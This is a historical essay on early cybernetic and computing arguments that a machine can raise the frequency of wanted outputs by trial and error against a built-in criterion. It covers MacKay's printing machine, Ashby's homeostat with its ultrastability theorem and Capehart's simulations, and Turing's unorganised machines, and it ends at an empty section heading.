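# Early Arguments That a Machine Can Improve Its Own Outputs Toward a Built-In Criterion (1940s to early 1960s)

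## The claim and the setting in which it was made

Between about 1940 and the early 1960s, some psychiatrists, physiologists, mathematicians and engineers, most of them in Britain and the United States, argued that a machine could improve its own behaviour. In their account, the designer builds in a *criterion of desirability*, a rule that marks some results as wanted and others as unwanted. The machine then changes itself by trial and error, and wanted results become more frequent without the designer having to specify which changes it should make.

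Many of these people took part in cybernetics, a science of control in animals and machines that the MIT mathematician Norbert Wiener named in 1947, as Asaro recounts in *An historical essay on cybernetics*. Others wrote programs for the early digital computers. Together they produced a few devices, paper designs and programs. The British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby built the homeostat, which changed its own connections at random until it became stable. Alan Turing proposed a scheme for teaching a machine with signals of pleasure and pain. Others simulated nerve networks in which reward made a response more likely, and Arthur Samuel wrote a program that played checkers. In *A Brief History of Learning Classifier Systems*, Bull (2014) counts the work of Turing and Samuel, and one of the simulated networks, among the beginnings of reinforcement learning, the branch of computer science that studies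 learning by trial and error.

### The argument and its terms

The physicist Donald MacKay gave an example in a lecture in London on 17 November 1952, published as *From Mechanism to Mind* (MacKay, 1953). He asked his audience to imagine a printing machine with 5,000 keys, one for each word in its vocabulary. If some mechanism punches the keys at random, the machine prints a jumble. Sensible sequences would come more often if the chance of each key depended on the words just printed, so that after "eaten my" the names of foods became likely and the names of inedible things unlikely. MacKay admitted that supplying all these chances by hand would be a prodigious labour. With 5,000 words there are 25 million possible pairs, and each pair needs its own 5,000 chances. He proposed instead to send the machine a signal for each sequence, according to whether it made sense, and to let the signals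 raise or lower the chances.

The example illustrates each term in the argument. The machine's *state* is its complete condition at one moment, including both the last words printed and the whole table of chances. The state and the input together determine what the machine does next or, if the machine has a random element, how likely each next step is. Only the table is a *setting*, the part of the state that determines how the machine responds and that trial and error may change. *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, 1943) defines *output* as any change that an object produces in its surroundings; here it is the printed word. *Feedback* is a path by which the results of the output return to affect later output, and here the signals provide that path. The *criterion* is the rule that separates sense from nonsense. *Reinforcement* is the resulting change in the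 table, which makes a response more likely after a good result or less likely after a bad one.

With these terms the argument runs as follows.

1. A machine's state includes settings, and the settings govern which output follows a given input.
2. The designer fixes a criterion at the start, and the criterion marks each result as wanted or unwanted.
3. An unwanted result changes the settings.
4. A wanted result leaves the settings as they are, or entrenches them.

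Therefore wanted outputs become more probable as the machine goes on running.

This numbered form is a reconstruction. Writers of the period gave the parts of the argument separately, usually while describing a particular device. MacKay comes nearest to joining them. In his account, signals of success or failure control the probabilities of the machine's sequences, and meaningful sequences become more likely. His version still departs from premise 2, because in its simplest form the criterion is held by a person who corrects the machine as one would correct a child. MacKay added that the machine could in principle extract its own corrective signals from a large supply of English text, but he did not explain how. He may have had the main idea two years earlier, since *Mind-like Behaviour in Artefacts*, a paper he read on 13 November 1950, already moves from goal-seeking mechanisms to a "probabilistic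 reasoning-mechanism".

Wesley Clark and Belmont Farley, two researchers at MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, came closer to the idea of a criterion inside the system. They divided their simulated network into a part that turns inputs into outputs and a "modifier" that alters the first part's parameters. In *Generalization of Pattern Recognition in a Self-Organizing System*, Clark and Farley (1955) wrote that the modifier acts "according to certain fixed criteria". They were summarising a system they had first reported in 1954, which had run on a computer, whereas MacKay's printer was imaginary. In 1954 the mathematician Marvin Minsky also completed a doctoral thesis with reinforcement in its title, *Theory of neural-analog reinforcement systems and its application to the brain-model problem*.

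The claim could also be dated to 1940. Asaro credits a paper Ashby published that year with the first statement of the central concepts of cybernetics. He describes Ashby's idea as a mechanism that changes its internal configuration at random until it finds one that meets a goal, which is most of the argument. But Asaro's summary does not clearly separate the 1940 paper from the homeostat of the late 1940s, so 1940 is an uncertain date for the full claim.

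The argument's appeal is clearer when compared with the ordinary view of programming at the time. Willis Ware of the RAND Corporation, who chaired a session on learning machines at a 1955 computer conference, put that view strictly. In *Introduction to Session on Learning Machines* (1955), he wrote that a machine can be said to "think" only to the extent that its designers have examined every situation that might arise and written a program with an unambiguous criterion for each. Ware's criterion specifies what the machine should do, whereas the criterion in premise 2 is used only to grade what it has done. A designer can often write a grading rule without knowing the right response to a single situation, just as a person with no skill at chess can recognise a checkmate.

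### A machine with four settings

For example, suppose a machine has four settings, only one of which gives wanted outputs. The machine first tries a setting drawn at random. If the result is wanted, it keeps the setting; otherwise it draws again from all four with equal chances, so it may draw the same bad setting twice.

Each draw misses the good setting with probability 3/4. All of the first *n* draws miss it with probability (3/4)^*n*, and so the chance that the machine has found the good setting after *n* draws is

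1 − (3/4)^*n*.

This comes to 25% after one draw, 44% after two, 76% after five and 94% after ten. On average the machine needs four draws.

The tenth draw has the same one-in-four chance of finding the good setting as the first. The rise from 25% to 94% comes entirely from premises 3 and 4 together, because the machine replaces bad settings and keeps the good one. If it kept every setting, good or bad, it would never move past its first draw, and the chance of a good setting would stay at 25%. If it redrew after every result, it would spend only 25% of its time in the good setting.

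So far the criterion has made no mistakes. Let it now wrongly reject the good setting with probability *e* on each trial, while it still rejects every bad setting correctly. The machine no longer settles for good, but one can work out the share of trials, *g*, that it spends in the good setting over a long run. It leaves the good setting when the criterion errs and the new draw falls on one of the three bad settings, which happens on a share *g* × *e* × 3/4 of all trials. It enters the good setting from a bad one on a share (1 − *g*) × 1/4. Over a long run departures and arrivals must balance, and setting the two expressions equal gives

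*g* = 1/(1 + 3*e*).

For *e* = 0.1 this is 77%. The criterion is wrong only one time in ten, and only about one kind of setting, but each false rejection loses more than one trial. The machine holds the good setting for ten trials on average, then rejects it by mistake and spends an average of three trials on bad settings before finding it again. It therefore spends ten out of every thirteen trials on the good setting, or 77%. With *e* = 1 the formula gives 25%, the same as for a machine that never keeps a setting.

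The damage also grows with the number of settings. With one good setting among *K*, the formula becomes 1/(1 + (*K* − 1)*e*), so a machine with a thousand settings and the same 10% error would spend about 1% of its time in the good one.

The example assumes several conditions that the premises leave out. A good setting exists, and the redrawing can reach it. The surroundings do not change, so a setting that was good yesterday is still good today. The verdict comes immediately and applies to the setting then in use, whereas in checkers the result comes only after dozens of moves. Without some version of these conditions, the four premises can all be true and the conclusion false, as with a machine that has four settings, all bad, and so satisfies every premise but redraws forever.

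### The law of effect

The idea that good results preserve a behaviour and bad results remove it came from the study of animals. Bull traces the study of trial-and-error learning to the American psychologist Edward Thorndike and his "law of effect" of 1911. Thorndike had shut cats in boxes that opened when the animal pulled a loop or pressed a lever. A cat would scratch and push at everything until it happened on the right movement. Over repeated trials it dropped the useless movements and escaped sooner. Thorndike's law generalises from such cases to say that a response to a situation becomes more likely to recur in that situation if satisfaction follows it, and less likely if discomfort does.

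Premises 3 and 4 come close to restating this in mechanical terms, with two differences. First, under Thorndike's law each satisfaction strengthens a connection a little, whereas the machine with four settings keeps or discards a setting entirely. MacKay's weighted keys are closer to Thorndike's law in this respect, as are Clark and Farley's connection weights, which move up or down one unit at a time. Second, the law ties a response to a situation, so an animal can learn to do one thing in one box and another in the next, but the machine with four settings faces only one situation.

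Applying the law of effect to machines instead of animals removed an old difficulty. If the only evidence that a result satisfied a cat is that the cat repeats the behaviour, the law means little more than that animals repeat what they repeat. Thorndike defined a satisfying state as one that the animal does nothing to avoid and often acts to preserve, but this definition still depends on behaviour. In a machine, the criterion is a piece of equipment or a line of program. An engineer can inspect it before the machine has done anything, then check whether the outputs that meet it become more frequent.

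In his lecture, MacKay called his key principle, in effect, one of "natural selection", in which random variation supplied the sequences and corrective signals weeded them out. He did not himself appeal to Thorndike.

### Purpose as negative feedback

The law of effect describes how behaviour changes, but it doesn't explain how a mechanism can have a goal. Many engineers and philosophers thought that talk of goals did not belong in a description of a machine. In their 1943 paper, the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth, Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow tried to make such talk respectable. The paper came out of Wiener and Bigelow's wartime attempt to build a predictor for anti-aircraft guns, which would forecast where an aircraft would be by the time a shell reached it. The project failed, as Pickering notes in *The Birth of Cybernetics*, but it led Wiener to think of purposeful behaviour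 as the action of a system that reduces the gap between its present condition and a goal.

Rosenblueth and colleagues defined purposeful behaviour by dividing behaviour into successively narrower classes. They defined behaviour as any change of an object with respect to its surroundings. It is active if the object supplies the energy for it, and passive if not, as when someone throws a stone. Active behaviour is purposeful if one may interpret it as directed to a final condition, in which the object reaches a definite relation to some other object or event. A torpedo that seeks its target fits this definition because the goal is part of how it operates. The definition excludes many other machines. A roulette wheel is designed to have no goal. A clock serves its owner's purpose and runs in an orderly way, but its movement doesn't tend toward a final condition. A gun can also serve a purpose,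 but reaching the target is not part of how the gun itself works.

The goal enters through *negative feedback*. "Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" (1943) distinguishes this from a looser engineering sense of feedback, in which some of a device's output returns as input, as in an amplifier whose returned signal adds to the original. In negative feedback, the difference between the object's position and the goal's controls the behaviour and restrains outputs that would overshoot. Some purposeful acts don't use such signals once they have begun. A frog's strike at a fly, for example, is over too quickly for any report from the fly to correct it. Continuous correction works better, particularly when the goal moves.

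The paper removed one objection to premise 2, the traditional complaint that explanation by purposes requires a future event to cause a present one. A machine can contain a standard and act on its distance from that standard without any such causation. The paper conceded that "may be interpreted" was vague, and the philosopher Richard Taylor took up its account in *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness*. The argument about self-improvement avoids much of that dispute because its premises refer only to a criterion, not to a purpose.

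But steering toward a fixed goal is not yet learning. As the torpedo runs, its rudder moves, its heading changes and the error shrinks, but the rule that connects a given error to a given rudder movement stays the same. Given the same error, the torpedo will make the same correction on its hundredth trial as on its first. The thermostat, which MacKay used to introduce goal-seeking, also follows a fixed rule. Someone can turn the dial to a new temperature, but repeated use doesn't change how the switch responds to the mercury.

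An example from the 1943 paper shows the gap. Rosenblueth and colleagues described a machine that pursues a moving light and overshoots badly. The overshoot produces a stronger signal in the opposite direction, so the machine swings back too far, and the swings grow until it misses the light altogether. (They compared this to patients with damage to the cerebellum, whose hands shake more and more as they bring a glass of water to their mouths.) The machine has feedback and a goal, but it fails because it corrects too strongly. The feedback that steers it does not change the setting that determines how strongly it corrects, so it will keep failing in the same way. To correct this fault itself, the machine would need a second feedback path, described in premises 3 and 4, from the failure to that setting.

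Predicting does not require learning either, since a machine could extrapolate by a fixed rule and never revise it. Rosenblueth and colleagues gave the example of a cat that runs to where the mouse is going to be, which they called first-order prediction. The cat does better than an amoeba that only follows its source. They did not claim to have mechanised learning. They expected that if an engineer of their day modelled a robot on an animal, it could move faster and with more strength than the animal, but its learning and memory "would be quite rudimentary".

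### The groups and the dates

The people who tried to supply the missing path worked in three overlapping circles. In the United States, the Josiah Macy Foundation paid for the Macy conferences, ten small meetings on feedback in biological and social systems held from March 1946 into the early 1950s. Asaro lists anthropologists, psychologists and philosophers among the participants, along with the mathematician John von Neumann and several founders of cybernetics. In Britain, the physiologist John Bates founded the Ratio Club in 1949, a dining and discussion circle whose members included Ashby, Turing, MacKay and the neurophysiologist W. Grey Walter. Unlike the Macy group, its members wanted to build things. Walter's "tortoises" of 1948–49 were small wheeled robots that wandered about until their batteries ran low, then headed for a light over the hutch where they could recharge. They charmed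 the public, but their responses were wired in and, like the torpedo's, did not change with experience.

The third circle was Lincoln Laboratory, which belonged to MIT and was funded by the American armed services. Its researchers had time on a digital computer, which most of the cyberneticians lacked, so Clark and Farley could simulate a network instead of building one in hardware. Their colleague Oliver Selfridge worked on recognising printed letters. His *Pandemonium* (Selfridge, 1959) gave one of the plainest late statements of the ambition, proposing a process that "can adaptively improve itself" at recognising patterns where nobody can adequately specify the problem in advance. The circles were in touch with each other. Walter Pitts, a mathematician from the founding group of cybernetics, was an invited commentator at the 1955 session where Clark, Farley and Selfridge spoke.

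Their subject was usually called the *self-organizing system*, which in the 1950s meant a system that changes its basic structure as a result of its experience and environment. Principia Cybernetica Web's *Self-Organizing System* credits the term to Farley and Clark in 1954, but it had already appeared in the title of Ashby (1947), *Principles of the Self-Organizing Dynamic System*. Ashby began that paper by reporting that people widely denied that a machine could be self-organizing.

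| Year | Work | Bearing on the argument |
|---|---|---|
| 1911 | Thorndike's law of effect | Results make responses more or less likely |
| 1940 | Ashby's "Adaptiveness and Equilibrium" | Adaptation as a property of physical mechanisms |
| 1943 | Rosenblueth and colleagues | Purpose as negative feedback |
| 1947 | Ashby | Reorganisation in a determinate machine |
| 1948 | Turing's "Intelligent Machinery" | A design for training by pleasure and pain |
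| 1952 | Ashby's *Design for a Brain* | The theory of the homeostat at book length |
| 1952 | MacKay's lecture, in print in 1953 | Success signals that control output probabilities |
| 1954 | Farley and Clark's first network paper | Perhaps the first reinforcement learning on a computer, in Bull's judgement |
| 1954 | Minsky's thesis | A theory of reinforcement in nerve-like networks |
| 1959 | Samuel's checkers paper | A program that adjusts its own estimates of a position |
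| 1959 | Selfridge | Self-improvement in pattern recognition |

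## Ashby's homeostat, which changes at random until it is stable

The light-chasing machine of 1943 kept failing because its failures had no effect on the setting that caused them. Ashby had been working since 1940 on a mechanism in which failure would change the setting. According to Asaro, he started from homeostasis, the physiologist Walter Cannon's term for the processes that hold a body's temperature, blood pressure and blood sugar steady. Ashby's *essential variables* are the quantities that must stay within limits if a system is to survive or succeed. When they go outside those limits, the mechanism changes at random until they return. He first called this a "functional circuit" and only later recognised it as feedback.

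In his 1945 paper "The Physical Origin of Adaptation by Trial and Error", Ashby looked for the source of trial and error in physics rather than in a special property of living things. Asaro dates the machine that tested this idea to 1947. Ashby described it in the magazine *Electronic Engineering* in 1948 and gave the full theory in a book in 1952.

### Adaptation as stability

In *Design for a Brain*, Ashby (1952) used the example of a kitten. When it first meets a fire, a kitten may walk almost into it, spit at it, dab at it or stalk it. Later it settles at a distance where it is warm without being burned. Ashby wanted to know what sort of mechanism could change its behaviour like this, and why the change should usually be for the better.

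Ashby first treated adaptation as a kind of stability. An animal is adapted, on his account, when its behaviour keeps its essential variables within the limits it needs to survive. A system is stable in a region if its variables, once inside, never leave. The kitten and the fire together form a stable system once the kitten backs away when too hot and moves closer when too cold. This definition makes the problem easier to handle, because engineers already had tests for stability. It also narrows the problem, because a system either stays within its limits or does not, so the definition cannot rank two kittens that both survive.

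Ashby's second step was to explain changes in behaviour through variables that hold one value for a while and then jump to another, which he called step-functions. His example was a machine that breaks. If its speed or voltage goes too far from the usual value, some part gives way, and the machine behaves differently afterwards. In what he called *ultrastability*, a system's settings jump in this way whenever its essential variables go too far from their normal values, and otherwise stay where they are. The limit that triggers a jump must lie well inside the limit of survival, so that the jump comes early enough.

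### The four units

The homeostat consists of four similar boxes, each with a pivoted magnet on top. The magnet carries a wire that dips into a trough of water with an electrode at each end. As the magnet swings, the voltage on the wire changes, and a valve turns this voltage into a current roughly proportional to the magnet's distance from the centre. Each box sends its current to the other three and back to itself. The incoming currents run through coils around the magnet and push it. When any magnet moves, it therefore changes the forces on all four.

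A commutator determines which way each incoming current pushes, and a potentiometer determines how much of it gets through. An operator can fix these settings by hand or leave them to each unit's *uniselector*, a stepping switch with 25 positions. Each position connects different values, which Ashby took from a published table of random numbers. When a needle swings about 45 degrees from the centre, a relay closes and that unit's switch steps one position every two or three seconds until the needle comes back.

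Four switches with 25 positions each give 25 × 25 × 25 × 25 = 390,625 combinations. In *Design for an Intelligence-Amplifier* (1956), Ashby put the number at about 300,000 without explaining the difference. He notes in the book that the values on the switches are not all different, so the lower figure may account for repeats, or he may have been quoting from memory.

The homeostat's randomness is entirely in its wiring. Once Ashby had built the random numbers into the switches, the positions of the four needles and four switches at any moment determined what the machine would do next. A change is "random" only in the sense that the values at a switch's next position are unrelated to the values that would make the machine stable.

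The machine's criterion also differs a little from what Ashby wanted, which was needles that come to rest at the centre and resist any push away from it. The relay detects only a needle that has gone too far, so a needle that swung for ever between 30 degrees left and 30 degrees right would never trip it. Ashby admitted that such cases exist but argued that in practice small accidental knocks get rid of them. A knock is more likely to push a needle over the limit if the needle spends its time near the limit than if it rests at the centre, so knocks tend to eliminate the poorer settings.

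### One run, step by step

The simplest record in the book comes from a single unit that feeds its output back to itself through its switch.

1. The setting at the start happens to be good. The operator pushes the needle aside, and it returns to the centre.
2. The operator reverses the polarity of the connection. The current that pushed the needle home now pushes it outward, and the needle runs away from the centre faster and faster.
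3. The needle passes the limit, the relay closes and the switch steps once. The new value happens to reverse the push again, so the needle comes back. Another shove from the operator confirms that it now resists displacement.
4. The operator reverses the polarity a second time. The needle runs away again, and three new positions in turn fail to bring it back. The fourth succeeds, and the switch stops.

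If *x* is the needle's distance from the centre, and *a* stands for the direction and strength of the feedback, the unit obeys

*dx*/*dt* = *ax*, which gives *x*(*t*) = *x*(0)e^(*at*).

When *a* is negative, any displacement shrinks toward zero, but when *a* is positive, the displacement grows until the relay closes. The operator's reversal changes the sign of *a*, and the switch then steps until it reaches a value that makes *a* negative again.

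Ashby compared the homeostat with an autopilot, which levels an aeroplane by moving the ailerons against any roll. If a mechanic connects the ailerons backwards, the autopilot makes every roll worse until the plane crashes. A homeostat in its place would also make the roll worse at first, but its switches would then step through other connections until one levelled the plane. From then on it would behave like a correctly wired autopilot.

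The switch must pause for two or three seconds between steps, because when it reaches a good setting the needle is still beyond the limit and takes time to return. If the switch stepped again at once, it would discard the good setting. The machine with four settings wasted many of its trials through the same kind of false rejection. But if the pause is too long, a bad setting has time to do damage.

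### What stability requires of the whole

With several units the push on each needle depends on all of them. Ashby derived the equations from the forces on a magnet. If friction is large compared with the magnet's inertia, its speed is proportional to the total push on it, and with a suitable unit of time the first needle obeys

*dx*₁/*dt* = *a*₁₁*x*₁ + *a*₁₂*x*₂ + *a*₁₃*x*₃ + *a*₁₄*x*₄.

The other three needles have equations of the same form. The coefficient *a*₁₂ gives the effect of unit 2 on unit 1, and *a*₁₁ gives the effect of unit 1 on itself. When a switch steps, some of these coefficients change.

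The solutions are sums of terms in e^(*λt*), where the numbers *λ* are the roots (now usually called eigenvalues) of the matrix of coefficients. The needles return to the centre from every small displacement exactly when all the roots have negative real parts. One root with a positive real part is enough to make the needles run away from the centre.

For two units the test reduces to two inequalities:

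*a*₁₁ + *a*₂₂ < 0 and *a*₁₁*a*₂₂ − *a*₁₂*a*₂₁ > 0.

Suppose each unit damps itself, with *a*₁₁ = *a*₂₂ = −1, and the cross-effects are *a*₁₂ = 2 and *a*₂₁ = −2. The second expression is then 1 + 4 = 5, and the pair is stable. If an operator reverses *a*₂₁ to +2, the expression becomes 1 − 4 = −3 and the needles run away. Two simple changes would each bring the expression back to 5, reversing *a*₂₁ again or reversing *a*₁₂ as well. If the operator holds *a*₂₁ fixed by hand, the machine can make only the change to *a*₁₂.

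With three or more units, checking the parts does not settle whether the whole is stable. One of Ashby's examples has these coefficients:

| | Effect of unit 1 | Effect of unit 2 | Effect of unit 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| On unit 1 | −3 | −2 | 2 |
| On unit 2 | −6 | −5 | 6 |
| On unit 3 | −5 | 2 | −4 |

Each unit is stable while the other two stay still, and each pair is stable while the third stays still, yet the three together are unstable. (The determinant of the table is +10. It equals the product of the three roots, which would be negative if all three had negative real parts.) Whether a switch position in the homeostat is good or bad therefore depends on the positions of the other switches, so the relevant number is 390,625 combinations, not 100 separate positions.

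Ashby thought the designer of an ultrastable system would need to know much less. To make a linear system of a thousand variables stable by hand, someone must adjust at least a thousand parameters correctly. An ultrastable system of the same size needs, by his count, only about six kinds of specification, such as which variables are essential and where the limits lie, and the builder can repeat these for every part. But the machine then has to search for stability itself, and by Ashby's own estimates the search takes hopelessly long in large systems that have to find everything at once.

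### Selection by equilibrium

In the 1956 paper Ashby restated the principle without magnets or valves. Someone who wants to change a system X couples it to a selecting part S, so that each affects the other. The whole can be at rest only if both parts are. If S is built so that it can rest only when X meets the wanted condition, then the whole can rest only under that condition too. Ashby described S as having a power of veto over the resting states of X.

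In the homeostat, X is the needles and the circuits that connect them, and S is the apparatus that changes those circuits when the needles are not stable at the centre. Ashby also had larger uses in mind, in which X might be a country's economy and the wanted condition fewer than 100,000 people unemployed, fewer than ten crimes of violence a week and no family with an income below £500 a year.

He then gave the principle as a theorem, which needs the following parts. Time moves in steps. Let *ξ* be the state of X, and *σ* the state of S, which acts as the setting. A rule *g* assigns to each *ξ* one of two verdicts, *γ*₁ for unwanted and *γ*₂ for wanted. A random quantity *ν* supplies variety. At each step the two states change together:

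*ξ* becomes *X*_*σ*(*ξ*), and *σ* becomes *S*_*γ*,*ν*(*σ*), where *γ* = *g*(*ξ*).

The first expression says that the setting determines how X moves. The second says that the verdict and the random quantity determine what happens to the setting. The designer must build S so that, for every setting *σ* and every value of *ν*,

*S*_*γ*₁,*ν*(*σ*) ≠ *σ* and *S*_*γ*₂,*ν*(*σ*) = *σ*.

An unwanted condition always changes the setting, and a wanted one never does.

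**Theorem.** If the pair (*ξ*, *σ*) settles at a state (*ξ*\*, *σ*\*) that it never leaves, then *g*(*ξ*\*) = *γ*₂.

**Proof.** Since the pair stays where it is, the setting *σ*\* does not change, whatever the value of *ν*. If the verdict on *ξ*\* were *γ*₁, the setting would have to change. So the verdict is *γ*₂.

The two requirements on S are premises 3 and 4 of the argument in strict form, and the proof uses little else. The theorem shows what is true if the process settles, but not that it will settle or how soon. The earlier machine with four bad settings never settles. A machine whose needle has jammed against its stop also never settles, because its switch keeps moving even though the needle is at rest.

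Ashby wrote as though settling could be taken for granted. He compared the designer with an engineer who hauls ore up a mine-shaft by coupling it to a process that will happen naturally anyway. In his account, the designer only has to start the system, and it will reach equilibrium and with it the wanted condition. The theorem does not justify that confidence. It would be justified under the further assumption that, from any condition, the machine has at least some fixed chance of finding a good setting and settling there within some fixed number of steps. The chance of still being unsettled then shrinks toward zero, as it did for the machine with one good setting in four. The homeostat has a finite number of settings, and if no combination suited some disturbance, its switches would keep turning indefinitely.

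### Reversed connections, a glass fibre and a trainer

The book prints traces of several runs in which Ashby interfered with the machine. In one, two units acted on each other. Ashby controlled unit 1's effect on unit 2 by hand, and a switch controlled unit 2's effect on unit 1. When he reversed the effect he controlled, the needles moved further and further from center. The switch's first change reversed the other effect and restored stability, as in the arithmetic above. When he repeated the reversal, the machine needed three changes to become stable. A ring of three units compensated in the same way.

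Ashby compared these runs with surgery on monkeys. Roger Sperry had cut the nerves to the muscles that bend and straighten a spider monkey's arm, then rejoined them crosswise. The animal's movements were badly confused at first, then improved until it could move about almost normally. The comparison shows that a simple mechanism can produce the same outcome, but it is weaker evidence that the monkey's brain adapted in the same way.

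In another test, Ashby joined two of the magnets with a light glass fibre so that they could move only together, a complication nobody had thought of when the machine was built. The system became unstable, and its switches stepped until it reached new settings that were stable with the fibre in place. When he removed the fibre, the system became unstable again. The new settings had depended on the fibre, although no part of the machine contained a description of it.

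To train the machine by punishment, Ashby joined three units and acted as the trainer. He pushed needle 1 and watched needle 2. If needle 2 moved in the same direction, he forced needle 3 past its limit, which made the switches step. Needle 2 moved in the same direction on the first two tests, and he punished the machine each time. On the next three tests, it moved in the opposite direction.

The limits on the needles were the only criterion built into the machine. The trainer enforced his own rule by forcing a needle out of bounds whenever the machine broke it. If the trainer is counted as part of the system, the punished settings were, in Ashby's terms, unstable. The machine took two rounds of changes, which is unremarkable, since random redrawing would also take two on average if half of the available settings gave the right response.

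### A simulation with up to ten units

A single successful run, even one that Ashby calls typical, does not show how often the machine fails. Capehart (1967) reported some counts in *Digital Simulation of the Homeostat Modified to Show Memory and Learning*. For his doctorate at the University of Oklahoma, he programmed the equations on an IBM 1410 computer, with coefficients drawn at random from the whole numbers between −9 and 9. When a variable crossed its limit, the program redrew the coefficients for the other units' effects on that unit, but kept the one for the unit's effect on itself. The program stopped if the system had not reached stability after a set number of changes.

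Capehart repeated two of Ashby's experiments. In the reversal test, one unit's effect on itself changed sign from time to time, and the program had to find coefficients that kept the system stable with either sign. The punishment test followed Ashby's rule for needles 1 and 2.

| Test | Units | Runs | Runs that adapted | Average changes in those runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reversal | 2 | 10 | 9 | 1.2 |
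| Reversal | 4 | 10 | 6 | 6.2 |
| Reversal | 7 | 5 | 2 | about 20 |
| Punishment | 4 | 9 | 6 | 2.8 |
| Punishment | 7 | 5 | 2 | 7.5 |
| Punishment | 10 | 9 | 0 | none adapted |

These samples are small, and the averages make adaptation look quicker than it was because they leave out the failures. A simulated machine the size of the homeostat failed in about a third of its runs, and none of the ten-unit runs succeeded.

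The figures for four or more units also depend on the programmer having made every unit's effect on itself negative, so that each unit tended to damp its own movements. When Capehart chose the signs of these effects at random, only one of nine four-unit runs adapted in the reversal test, and none of nine did in the punishment test. The random search worked tolerably well only after the programmer had used an understanding of feedback to exclude most of the bad settings.

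### Keeping earlier successes

Ashby admitted the homeostat's failures and claimed some of them as evidence in its favour, because he wanted to copy the brain and brains fail too. If the homeostat drifted toward a state that would suddenly release a powerful spring and drag its needles away, it would do nothing to avoid that state. Ashby's reply was that a pike chasing minnows into a sheet of glass gets no warning either. This defence suits a theory of the brain better than a claim about what machines can achieve.

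He offered no such defence of the machine's main weakness. If the homeostat adapts to one environment, then to a second, and then returns to the first, it has to search again from the beginning, because the second search has usually destroyed the settings that the first found and the machine keeps no record of them. The new search is no faster than the original one. Ashby remarked that a child who learns two times three does not thereby forget two times two. Wanted outputs do become more probable while the homeostat deals with one disturbance, but it does not get better at searching with experience.

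One set of settings can sometimes serve two environments. Ashby showed this by reversing one connection at intervals until the machine found settings that were stable in both positions, after which the reversals no longer made it change its settings. The machine is less likely to find such settings as the number of environments grows, because the same settings must work in all of them.

Ashby's answer was to divide the system into parts. If a machine consists of many small ultrastable systems with no connections between them, each can search for its own stable setting without disturbing the others. Parts that have adapted stay adapted while the others search, so the number of adapted parts can only rise. Ashby cited the sea anemone as an example. An anemone that had learned to refuse filter paper soaked in meat juice on one side of its mouth still accepted it on the other side, and had to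 learn again there.

Complete separation is too crude for most behaviour, though, because an animal has to coordinate its parts. Ashby therefore proposed parts that interact at some times and not at others. He gave the example of a learner driver, who swerves when changing gear until practice makes steering independent of gear changes. Two parts can interact intermittently if they are linked through variables that are sometimes constant, because a variable passes on no change while it is constant.

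Ashby could then state when a system that adapts to environment A, and then to environment B, keeps its responses to A unchanged. It does so if and only if, during those responses, a wall of constant variables separates the active parts from the settings that changed for B. He called a system of many ultrastable parts with such intermittent links *multistable*, and thought the nervous system was roughly of this kind.

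The homeostat gave only limited support to this proposal. Ashby placed bars in the troughs of two units so that unit 1 interacted with unit 2 when its needle was on one side of the centre and with unit 3 when it was on the other. One switch position made the first pair stable but not the second. The next position made the second pair stable but the first unstable. Two positions later, the switch reached values that made both pairs stable, and it stopped. The run shows that a part can adapt to two neighbours in turn. But it lost an earlier adaptation along the way, because the same switch controlled both links. The argument that a machine can retain its earlier adaptations therefore rests on the reasoning about constant variables.

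Capehart gave his simulated homeostat a memory. The program sorted each problem into one of four classes that he had defined, tried the coefficients that had worked before in that class, and went back to random search only if they all failed. Starting with an empty memory, it solved 13 of 20 problems from memory and three by random search, and failed on four. After a short training sequence, it solved 18 of 20 new problems from memory. Old solutions often fit new problems partly because the equations are linear, so coefficients that bring the variables back from one small displacement bring them back from any other.

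Capehart also had the program count each stored solution's successes and try the most successful first. Over 34 problems, this cut the average number of stored solutions it had to try from 2.15 to 1.65. In other runs the gain was small or absent, which he attributed to the small number of stored solutions.

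## Turing's machine taught by pleasure and pain

The homeostat kept a good setting only until a later disturbance drove a needle out of bounds. In 1948 Turing described a machine that could make its successes last. A teacher sends it a pain signal or a pleasure signal. Pain cancels the machine's provisional changes, and pleasure makes them permanent.

The description comes from "Intelligent Machinery", a report Turing wrote for the National Physical Laboratory in London, where he had been designing a computer called the ACE. He had spent a year's leave in Cambridge studying whether a machine could learn from experience. Sir Charles Darwin, the laboratory's director, dismissed the report as a "schoolboy's essay" unfit for publication, and it was first published in 1968, fourteen years after Turing's death. Copeland and Proudfoot (1996), in *On Alan Turing's Anticipation of Connectionism*,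 found no mention of it in the work of Ashby or of Frank Rosenblatt, the psychologist who developed the best-known learning network of the late 1950s. Turing did write to Ashby in the 1940s that he was more interested in using the ACE to model the brain than in practical computing, but the report itself is very unlikely to have influenced the machines of the 1950s.

In a February 1947 lecture, Turing had already said that he wanted a machine that could learn from experience. He added that letting a machine alter its own instructions would provide the mechanism, but "this of course does not get us very far". Such a machine still needs a way to determine which alterations to keep.

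### Unorganised machines

Turing used the term *unorganised machines* for machines built largely at random. The simplest, which he called A-type, consists of many identical units, each in state 0 or 1. Each unit takes its input from two units picked at random. When a central clock ticks, a unit goes to 0 if both of its sources were at 1, and to 1 otherwise. Engineers now call this operation NAND, and circuits of NAND units can perform any logical operation.

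An A-type machine does not learn. With *N* units it has 2^*N* possible states, so it must eventually return to an earlier state, and from then on it repeats itself. Turing's five-unit example, which has 32 possible states, passes through three of them and then alternates between two others forever.

In a B-type machine, every connection between units runs through a small circuit with several settings. In one setting the circuit reverses the signal, turning 0 into 1 and 1 into 0. In another it always sends out 1, which effectively cuts the connection. Training a random network means choosing which connections to cut. Turing claimed that with enough units and the right settings such a machine could do any required job. This is false of the machine as he defined it. Copeland and Proudfoot give the counterexample of a circuit whose output is 1 only when exactly one of two inputs is 1. A unit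 that receives signals *a* and *b* through reversing connections computes 1 − (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*), which is 1 if either signal is 1. No combination of such units can output 1 when just one signal is 1 and 0 when both are. Copeland and Proudfoot repair the definition by putting two of the small circuits in each connection, since two reversals restore the original signal.

Turing was interested in these machines because he thought an infant's cortex was one. He argued that people on opposite sides of the English Channel speak different languages because of their training, not because the speech areas of their brains develop differently. A random network would also need few genes to specify it.

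The B-type has a practical drawback, though, because its trainer needs two extra inputs for every connection. Turing wanted to organise a machine through one or two inputs in all. He thought two might be enough, because a child's training depends largely on rewards and punishments.

### Character and situation

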